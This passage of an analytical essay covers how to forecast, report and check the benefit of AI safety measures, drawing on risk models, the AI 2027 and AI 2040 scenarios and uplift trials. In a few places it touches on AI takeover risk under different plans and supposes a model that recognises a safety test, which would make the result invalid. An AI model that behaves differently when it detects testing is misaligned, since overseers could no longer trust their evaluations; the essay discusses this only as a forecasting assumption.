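| Share of the 10% risk removed | Consumption worth giving up each year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 59% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 87.5% |

Even the amount in the first row is enormous, partly because AI makes survivors extremely rich in the model, so people are paying out of a much larger income. The results also depend heavily on how much people value extra wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, as assumed in the table, a planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction in exchange for the growth. If extra wealth matters somewhat less, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the acceptable chance is 0.28%.

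They conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. Their figures show that safety would be extremely valuable, but the conclusion also requires that more spending would make AI safer. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* states this condition explicitly. It starts from the much lower forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and argues that even low risks justify high spending if sufficiently cost-effective ways to reduce them exist.

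### Choosing a rule before knowing how safety research works

Effectiveness may matter much less once a budget is fixed. In a paper on computing power, Gan considers a regulator who divides one leading company's chips between capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator must set fixed shares before learning how safety research works. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received while AI advances to the level of top human experts, and the 12-month deadline from Gan's hazard model still applies.

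Gan describes 13 possible "technologies" for safety research. In some, research is a quarter or half as productive as in the main case, or its lessons apply less well to stronger models. In others, danger continues after AI reaches the final level. Three include capability spillover. The regulator picks the shares that minimize the largest regret across these technologies. Regret is the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares for someone who knows the technology.

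If customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end, the chosen rule gives 50% of computing power to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

| Technology | Risk under the rule | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 58.05% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 96.75% | 0 |
| Danger continues afterwards | 99.25% | 0 |
| Spillover | 58.68% | 5.44 |
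| Spillover, and safety research benefits from growing computing power | 36.18% | 5.90 |

The regret is zero in all ten technologies without spillover. If customers can't use the freed chips, the regulator chooses a different rule, and the regret in those ten is still at most 0.15 points. Without spillover, the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each rule, and roughly the same rule is best whether or not research is productive. Research productivity matters far more to a regulator who must promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline.

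The large regret under spillover is mostly a missed opportunity, since the same rule leaves only 0.6 points more risk than in the main case. When safety research also advances AI, customers get better models sooner and lose less, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the budget. An uninformed regulator has to choose shares that fit the budget even without spillover. Learning whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether research is unproductive would not reduce it.

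Gan's model has only one company, but in practice spillover could also help developers the measure doesn't cover. Suppose that in the running example this spillover raises the whole 2% risk by a tenth before the measure takes effect. The break-even effectiveness then rises from 20% to 30%, the expected net benefit halves to about 0.14 points, and the measure slightly increases the risk in the pessimistic branch. A forecaster should therefore ask who gains from the spillover before deciding whether it makes a measure better or worse.

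The middle rows of the table also show that a rule can have no regret and still leave catastrophe almost certain. Regret compares a rule only with the alternatives on the list, and if they all leave a risk near 100%, none can be much better than another. The list may also omit better rules. In the main case, a rule that moves safety research towards the start of the period lowers the risk to 51%, but Gan's regret calculation excludes such rules because their shares change over time.

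### Expected value when the weights are guesses

Anyone who accepts the weights has a strong reason to act on expected value. In the running example, the overall risk with the measure is 1.415%, the same as if the measure were known to remove 0.585 percentage points. So for a fixed harm, there is no reason to prefer a well-understood measure to a poorly understood one with the same average effect. A funder who chooses many independent measures by expected value can also expect the largest total reduction in risk.

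Manski objects that there may be no good reason to accept the weights. Stronger assumptions give more definite but less credible conclusions, and a probability that nobody can defend is a strong assumption. The 0.285 points in the example depend on three invented weights. In such cases Manski prefers minimax regret, because a choice whose largest regret is small is close to the best one whichever branch is true.

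But minimax regret involves guesses too, because someone has to choose the extremes and the baseline risk. It also ignores evidence that makes a branch less likely without ruling it out. The successful trial considered earlier cut the harmful branch's weight from 10% to 3%, but the largest regret from adopting the measure would not change.

When deciding whether to adopt a measure, it seems better to use expected value and check how wrong the weights would have to be to reverse the decision. If the central and optimistic branches keep their relative weights, the pessimistic branch would need a weight of 76% instead of 30% before the expected benefit fell below the 0.3 points needed to justify the measure. Few people who accept the branches would give it that much weight. If the measure needed a benefit of 0.55 points, a weight of 36% would be enough to reverse the decision, and nobody can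 tell 30% from 36% by judgement alone. Learning the true branch would then be worth 0.12 points instead of 0.045, so research into effectiveness is more valuable when a measure is this close to the threshold.

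## Reporting the branches so that readers do not mistake them

The person who decides whether to adopt a measure often sees only a written report of the forecast. When the expected benefit is close to the cost, misreading one number in that report can reverse the decision.

### A weak report and a sound one

A weak report of the running example might be a single sentence: "Experts estimate that the measure could cut the risk of an AI disaster by up to 60%." The 60% is correct for the optimistic branch, where the risk falls from 2% to 0.8%. But readers can't tell that this branch has only a one-in-five chance, that the measure raises the risk in another branch, or what the period and baseline risk are. A fall from 0.002% to 0.0008% is also a 60% cut, but if the harm costs $100 billion, as assumed, that cut would be worth $1.2 million instead of $1.2 billion.

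A sound report could use the table below. The sources are invented, like the numbers.

| Assumption | Effectiveness | Source of the value | Probability | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | | Survey of 40 forecasters | | 2% |
| Test result carries over to real use | 80% | Laboratory test | 20% | 0.8% |
| Experts are right | 40% | Median of an expert survey | 50% | 1.4% |
| Model recognised the test | 10% | The same test, if the model recognised it in 78% of runs | 20% | 1.85% |
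| Companies drop other checks | −20% | Experts' median, with the remaining risk doubled | 10% | 2.3% |
| Weighted average | 36% | | | 1.46% |

The labels state the assumptions, and the source column shows that only one of the four values is a direct test result. Readers who distrust the test can lower its weight and recalculate the average.

The forecaster should state the condition next to the table: a law puts the measure in force on a given date, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI then seems, and it covers 75% of the risk. The forecaster should state the baseline just as carefully. In the survey on biological risk, a reader who took the general forecast of 0.3% as the baseline would conclude that safeguards raise the risk to 0.4%.

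The report should also show how far the forecasters disagree. Suppose a quarter of the 40 put the baseline risk at 0.5% or less and a quarter put it at 5% or more. The expected benefit is about 0.14 percentage points at the lower figure and 1.35 at the higher one. The measure costs the equivalent of 0.3 points, so the disagreement could determine whether the measure is worth adopting. Readers who saw only the table would miss this. The weights can hide disagreement too. A 20% weight could come from five experts who each give the branch 20%, or from one who is certain of it and four who rule it out.

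Finally, the report should state what evidence, such as the trial considered earlier, would change the weights, and what the expected benefit would be after each possible result. Publishing these figures before the trial makes it harder to reinterpret the result.

Relative figures need an absolute figure beside them. In an experiment that David Malenka and colleagues published in 1993, 470 patients chose between two equally effective drugs for an imaginary serious disease, one described by its relative reduction in risk and the other by its absolute reduction. About 57% chose the drug described in relative terms, and 15% chose the other. The phrase "a 0.6% reduction" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a fall from 2% to 1.4% or from 2% to 1.988%. Writing "0.6 percentage points" makes clear that the fall is to 1.4%.

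### Risks under five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses a much shorter form, giving one estimate of the risk of AI takeover for each of five plans. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. The estimates range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

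These figures differ by 68 percentage points, or 91% of the higher figure, but Plan A would not necessarily reduce risk by that much. The plans differ in how much political will exists, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of world that adopts each plan, as in the example of alarming and calm worlds. The figures are also one person's estimates.

Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, though readers who looked only at the risks might also decide to work on Plan A. The value of the work depends on how much it changes the probability of each plan, as well as on the risk under each plan. Even if the difference in risk between Plans A and E were entirely caused by the plans themselves, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, while moving ten points between two plans whose risks differed by 20 points would lower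 it by 2.

### Two endings told as stories

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its branches as stories. The scenario follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research in 2027, and then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. They call the scenario their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they give neither ending a probability in their introduction.

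Readers therefore decide for themselves how likely each ending is. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of very powerful AI, considers the race ending the only realistic path and finds the other full of "wildly optimistic miracles". A reader who thought the two endings equally likely would take a very different forecast from the same text.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that the team chose what seemed the most likely continuation at each moment. Such a story can still be very unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, each with a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is under 3%. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they tried to pick the most likely course for the main developments but also had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving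 the AI's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail can only lower its probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be broken off that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, because it includes the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break that they hadn't thought of. A vivid account of how a safety measure succeeds could raise readers' estimates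 of its effectiveness in the same way.

Readers can also easily miss a caveat inside a long story. Many people who know how *AI 2027* ends have probably never read its warning that progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster. In the part that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the warning appears in a box between the late 2026 and January 2027 sections.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* makes the differences between its branches clearer. It builds five core scenarios from two variables, how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates its development, and gives each two endings. Readers are less likely to mistake one of ten endings for the forecast, but few will remember all ten.

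### A recommendation told as a story

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. The agreement moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but this disclaimer covers only the adoption of the plan, known as Plan A. The group regards the effects that follow as predictions, so the scenario is a conditional forecast of what happens once the plan is adopted.

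In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) distinguishes predictive scenarios from prescriptive ones and hopes people will write competing scenarios of both kinds. The labels are useful, but a single scenario can need both. *AI 2040* is prescriptive up to the agreement and mostly predictive after it. The forecaster should mark where a scenario changes from one to the other.

According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, the authors see a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does, and this is the relevant figure for judging the plan. A forecast of what will happen also has to include the chance that the plan is adopted. Multiplying the 5% to 20% by the roughly 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

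The 15% can't be compared directly with the 7% for Greenblatt's Plan A, because the figures come from different people and refer to different outcomes. They are easy to confuse because both plans are called "Plan A" and involve about ten years of international delay, and Greenblatt is a co-author of *AI 2040*.

Kokotajlo also mentioned the kind of news that could move probability from one branch to another. He told Lawfare he was very encouraged when 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow development. If a report lists such events in advance, readers can update the forecast themselves.

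### How news reports described the two scenarios

News outlets described the recommendation more accurately than the forecast. Axios' *First look* calls *AI 2040* a prescription, and Semafor describes it as advocacy. In Hungary, Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) explains that the group does not intend such scenarios as prophecies.

Press coverage of *AI 2027* often left out one of its endings. Semafor summarises it as a prediction that humanity will not survive if AI progress continues unchecked, and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) describes it as predicting humanity's destruction. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* does specify that this happens "in one outcome", though under a headline about a "doom timeline". Argentina's Perfil ran the headline *Cómo sería el día en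 el que la IA nos mate* ("What the day AI kills us would be like"), and only people who read the article would learn that the scenario doesn't claim this will happen.

Journalists simplify, and so does the AI Futures Project, which now writes that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". This summary keeps both endings but makes the second sound much less hopeful than the introduction to *AI 2027* did.

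The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several outlets, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared two different kinds of figure. One of them, 2027, was the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance, 2029 a 15% chance and later years the remaining 40%, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

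The Independent set 2027 beside a revised date of 2034 for superintelligence, which looks like a seven-year change, although the article also mentions a delay of about three years. The 2034 date came from a model that used median values for its inputs and was based on Lifland's assumptions, but the articles attributed it to Kokotajlo. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame for the confusion because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. By July 2026, according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

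Some readers treated even the recommendation as a forecast. Twyman, in *The Good News*, a personal blog, describes the dread that *AI 2027* caused, then the relief of learning that the date had moved 13 years to 2040. But that date assumes governments carry out the plan. An article on the German site F-NEWS, *AI 2040*, repeats that the scenario describes what should happen, then criticizes it as an unconvincing forecast because too many conditions have to hold at once. That is a fair reason to doubt that governments will adopt the plan, but not a reason to think it would fail if they did.

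### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued for years over a scenario called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. It was the highest of four standard pathways, none of which had a probability attached. But many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which suggests that it will happen if governments do nothing new.

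In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. The scenario generally requires coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century. They expected the policies then in place to lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They asked researchers to call RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case, and scenario designers to assess how likely each pathway is.

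Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for emissions up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on high emissions from land use, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below those in the scenario. Another defence of RCP8.5 is that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than standard models include, so a high-warming future remains possible even with lower emissions.

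The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A scenario can be useful for testing whether a sea wall would survive extreme conditions and still be a poor forecast. The label matters most when people use the scenario as a baseline, because a policy seems to prevent more damage compared with a worse future. In the running example, a measure that is 40% effective removes 0.6 percentage points of risk from a 2% baseline, but 1.5 points if the forecaster takes 5% from a worst-case scenario and calls it "business as usual".

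AI forecasters make similar choices when they call a branch the "default" or the "status quo". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the racing branch in *AI 2040*, Plan D, is the default. He can defend this because he expects companies to race unless something stops them. But a forecaster who uses the word should give the branch a probability and say which existing safeguards it includes. Forecasters should also label numbers chosen only as examples, such as the 75% and 40% that Gan turned into an estimate of how productive safety research is.

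### Whether to give a single number

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. One of his main examples comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation. In March 2010 it estimated that a major health reform would reduce budget deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The effect depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond, which nobody knew. Manski argues that the office should have published a range.

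The usual objection to reporting a range is that decision-makers need one figure. Manski repeats a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist offering a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A better argument for a single figure is that a budget office has to compare many bills on one scale, and that a range lets each side quote the end it prefers.

Choosing one action doesn't always require a single estimate. If the whole range lies above the break-even effectiveness, that is enough to justify the measure. If the range includes the break-even point, readers who see only a single estimate can't tell that the decision depends on the weights given to the branches. A government that has to rank many measures does need a common figure, and it can use the expected benefit. The report should then give this figure (0.54 points) together with the range from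 −0.3 to 1.2 and the weights behind the average.

Giving a numerical range reduced people's trust only slightly in five experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, though forecasters sometimes fear otherwise. The 5,780 participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and one of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. A purely verbal statement that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust more than a range did. These were estimates of present facts, so the loss of trust could be larger for forecasts of an AI disaster, which readers can't check.

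Readers interpret bare ranges differently. In three studies published in 2015, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked people how likely different values within a range were. Some thought all were about equally likely, while others thought the middle was more likely than the ends. Adding a best estimate led more people to favour the middle, and simple graphs reduced the disagreement. In two later studies, they found that people's motivations and political outlook affected which part of an ambiguous range they considered likely. Making the correct interpretation clear weakened this effect. These results are a reason to publish the branches' weights, because a supporter of the measure may otherwise assume that 80% effectiveness is likely and an opponent may assume 10%.

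Readers can misread probability words as easily as bare ranges. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they attached to terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, such as "very likely", which the panel defines as at least 90%. People's numbers were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came closer to its definitions when the text gave the numerical range beside each term. "The measure will probably work" is even vaguer, because in the running example it could mean either the 90% chance that the measure lowers the risk at all or the 70% chance that it lowers the risk by enough to be worth its cost.

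## Checking the forecasts against what happened

A forecaster who has published the branches can later compare them with events, but this is unusually hard for a forecast of benefit. The benefit is the difference between what happens with the measure and what happens without it. Only one of those cases will occur, and the harm may not happen in either.

Forecasters often score a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the central branch of the running example, the risk is 2% without the measure and 1.4% with it. If a government adopts the measure, nobody can score the 2% forecast. If the harm then doesn't happen, the 1.4% forecast scores 0.000196. A rival who wrongly thought the measure was perfect would have said 0.5% and received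 a better score of 0.000025. Even if 1.4% is exactly right, the rival will score better 98.6% of the time.

Scores would reliably identify the better forecaster only over a very long record. Suppose one person correctly gives a probability of 1.4% and another, who thinks the measure is useless, gives 2%. The first would need more than 4,000 separate five-year periods to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

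Researchers therefore use easier checks. They can score only the branches that came close to what happened, give the model the inputs that turned out to be true, score outcomes that are more common than the harm, or use simulated worlds in which they can run both branches.

### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

Epidemic modellers can check their forecasts more easily, because a disease keeps producing cases to count. Howerton and colleagues compared 14 rounds of projections from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub with what happened. A projection can fail because of wrong assumptions or a wrong model, so they checked the two separately.

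The assumptions did fairly well. Howerton and colleagues had data on 19 of the 28 axes, and for 14 of those the true value mostly lay between the two assumed levels. But in 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't allowed for became dominant, after 22 weeks on average. From then on, the scenarios no longer described the real epidemic.

To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of the projected weeks. In those weeks, the Hub's 95% intervals contained the true figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single team's intervals. For hospital admissions, the combined projection scored 39% better than assuming that admissions would stay the same.

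Accurate assumptions didn't guarantee an accurate projection. The scenarios whose assumptions were closest to events scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so projections based on less accurate assumptions sometimes did better. Before the Delta wave, the Hub's scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility for the variant, but the projections still missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour during the quiet early summer.

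This record covers cases, admissions and deaths, but not how many of them a vaccine campaign prevented. Howerton and colleagues didn't assess the difference between scenarios with and without an intervention, though they point out that a decision about the intervention depends on it. A model can predict totals accurately and still get the percentage reduction badly wrong, while overstating admissions by 20% in both scenarios would leave that percentage correct.

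They suggest that modellers could also rerun old projections with the assumptions that turned out to be true. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues did something similar for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, without rerunning the models. Each projection combined a climate model with an assumption about forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. Forcing depends partly on emissions, which depend on economies and governments, so a good climate model can still project the wrong temperature.

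Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming over time. Hausfather and colleagues then compared how much warming each projection and the real world showed per unit of forcing:

**Implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing**

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 matched observations. For example, a 1988 study projected too much warming in two of its three scenarios, but in both of those its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

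The comparison also exposed errors that had cancelled out. Several models from the 1970s predicted too much warming for a given forcing because they ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, so their temperature forecasts were about right.

The same check would work for a safety measure aimed at a harm that happens often enough to be counted. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 incidents of minor misuse a year without a new filter, and 700 with it. The table shows two invented outcomes.

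| | Forecast | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents without the filter | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Effectiveness | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Incidents with the filter | 700 | 960 | 700 |

The forecast of 700 looks poor in outcome A, although the forecaster was right about effectiveness. It looks perfect in outcome B, even though the forecaster was wrong about both coverage and effectiveness. To tell these cases apart, a company would need to estimate how many incidents would have happened without the filter, which it could do by withholding the filter from randomly chosen users.

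Dividing by the input works only when the response is roughly proportional to the input and follows it quickly. The remaining scenario from the 1988 study used the same climate model as the others but failed Hausfather and colleagues' test, because its forcing stopped rising after 2000 and temperatures respond with a delay. A safety measure that works only above some level of coverage, like the DNA screening considered earlier, would cause a similar problem because its benefit isn't proportional to coverage.

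### A trial that forecasters predicted

The best direct test of such forecasts in AI comes from a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 76 novices internet access and another 77 both internet access and the leading AI models of the time. Both groups had eight weeks, and the main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks.

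Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The table gives each group's median forecast. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
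| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.8** |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists' medians implied the smallest relative effect of AI, which was also the closest to the result. A forecaster can misjudge how hard a task is but be less wrong about how much a tool changes it. These comparisons are rough, because the groups were small and the difference between a group's medians isn't the same as the difference a typical member expected.

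The trial is much stronger evidence against some of these forecasts than others. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded. If their true chance of success had been 27%, as forecast, four or fewer successes would occur in about one in a million such trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group is still plausible, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

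The trial doesn't rule out a doubling either. Hong and colleagues put the ratio between the groups at 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, warns that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled all five estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

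Whether forecasts are too high or too low can also depend on the outcome being forecast. Scale AI describes a separate study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with AI consistently beat novices with only internet search and beat trained experts on several tests. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey had expected AI to match top virologists on a written test years later than it did, while Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected AI to give more practical help than it did. Raising every estimate of AI's impact to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

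The forecasters then reconsidered the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 who had predicted the trial's results best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeed and only 5% of those without it. This result raised their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. A safeguard that cancelled the whole effect would lower the risk by at most 0.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of 57%. Even that assumes the forecasters thought the AI's help would itself cause the extra risk, rather than being a sign of more dangerous AI in general.

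These results test forecasts of how much AI helps, but not forecasts of how much a safeguard reduces that help. The models in the trial had their safety classifiers switched off. Testing a safeguard would require another group that used the AI with the safeguard switched on. In 2025, the safeguard might have made little difference, because the AI had no clear effect. If a later model raised the success rate to 25% and a safeguard cut it to 15%, a trial would need about 250 people in each of the two AI groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

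Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. A repeat would show whether the forecasters have now overcorrected.

### Worlds that can run twice

In a simulation, researchers can run the same world with and without an intervention and score forecasts of both outcomes. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations compete. An AI forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for instance, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing and continue playing. Because they impose the change themselves, the outcome reflects the change's effect rather than the circumstances that would have led a civilisation to choose it.

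The researchers tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving a civilisation 500 gold. They compared each of nine AI models' ordinary forecasts with the forecasts it gave when told of the change. This information brought all nine models' forecasts closer to the outcome in the altered world. The average gains were small, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. For comparison, the models' average Brier scores on the benchmark's ordinary yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313.

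A control experiment with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is less reassuring. Adding a condition that changed nothing left its Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169. Adding the real change of government raised the score to 0.360, so the model was clearly responding to the change and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts were worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

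The forecasts also understated bad outcomes. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a civilisation's treasury fell below the model's 10th percentile about half the time at the longest horizons, when it should have done so only a tenth of the time. A pessimistic branch based on such a model would be far too mild.

Lee and colleagues call their interventions a demonstration, and skill at a game with fixed rules may not carry over to governments and companies. The researchers propose replaying each world many times with different random events and scoring forecasts against how often the predicted event happens. This would help with rare harms, because they could check a forecast of 1.4% against thousands of replays instead of one history.

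*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests newer models on a more practical problem. Ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast the effects of changes at 14 simulated bank call centres. The simulator replays the same calls with and without each change. On average, every model predicted the direction of every effect correctly, and the nine that completed enough runs scored 53% to 77% better than a forecast of no effect. But all the models overstated the size of the same three effects.

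| Change | Effect | Forecasts | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance for staff | Shorter calls | 9.0–12.6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| Offering to call people back | Shorter waits | 1.1–5.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| AI voice agent | More repeat contacts | 0.46–0.58 points | 0.10 points |

Siddiqui and Perera suspect that the models relied on vendors' claims, which the benchmark deliberately inflates. That would explain why the models overstated benefits better than it would explain why they overstated repeat contacts, which are a cost. The simulator's figures for AI tools come partly from published ranges and partly from assumptions, so the overstatement could be larger or smaller in a real call centre.

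They then asked 12 models to forecast the effects of 33 real changes at organisations, disguised so that the models were less likely to recall the results. The models' ranking on these changes closely matched their ranking in the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This shows that the simulator can help someone choose a forecaster, but not that the best forecaster gets the size of an effect right, partly because the scores also reward models for judging their own uncertainty well. Only six of the 33 changes were randomised trials. For the others, the "effect" was the difference between before and after, which could have had other causes.

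The overstatements range from 5% to 27-fold, so no standard discount would correct them. Even a fairly small overstatement could reverse a decision. In the running example, the expected benefit is 0.54 percentage points and the cost is 0.3, so the measure isn't worthwhile if the forecaster has overstated its benefit by a factor of more than 1.8. The 77 human forecasters overstated the extra success that AI would bring by more than that, at least in the trial's main result.

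### Whether existential-risk probabilities can inform policy

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts. They think that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that no forecaster can supply one. They don't object to people making these forecasts for research or private decisions.

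Insurers can justify the probability of a car accident by pointing to similar drivers, but there are no similar cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of how AI and the politics around it will develop. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero.

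A good record on other questions might show whose judgement to trust, though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. If the events' probabilities range from 0 to 100%, they calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

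Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score. If the organiser asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore detectable, though with difficulty, and simulated worlds could easily supply the questions. Skill at such questions may still not carry over to forecasting AI extinction.

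Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published numbers to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages forecasters to guess high, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. Their essay puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable view of what governments owe their citizens, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Defenders of forecasting add that calling a risk "negligible" is also a probability estimate,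 though a vaguer one.

Another reader pointed out that nobody has a clear picture of AI development without safety work, a problem that matters more for forecasts of benefit. Companies make their systems more reliable and controllable anyway because customers want that, and people disagree about how much companies would do unprompted.

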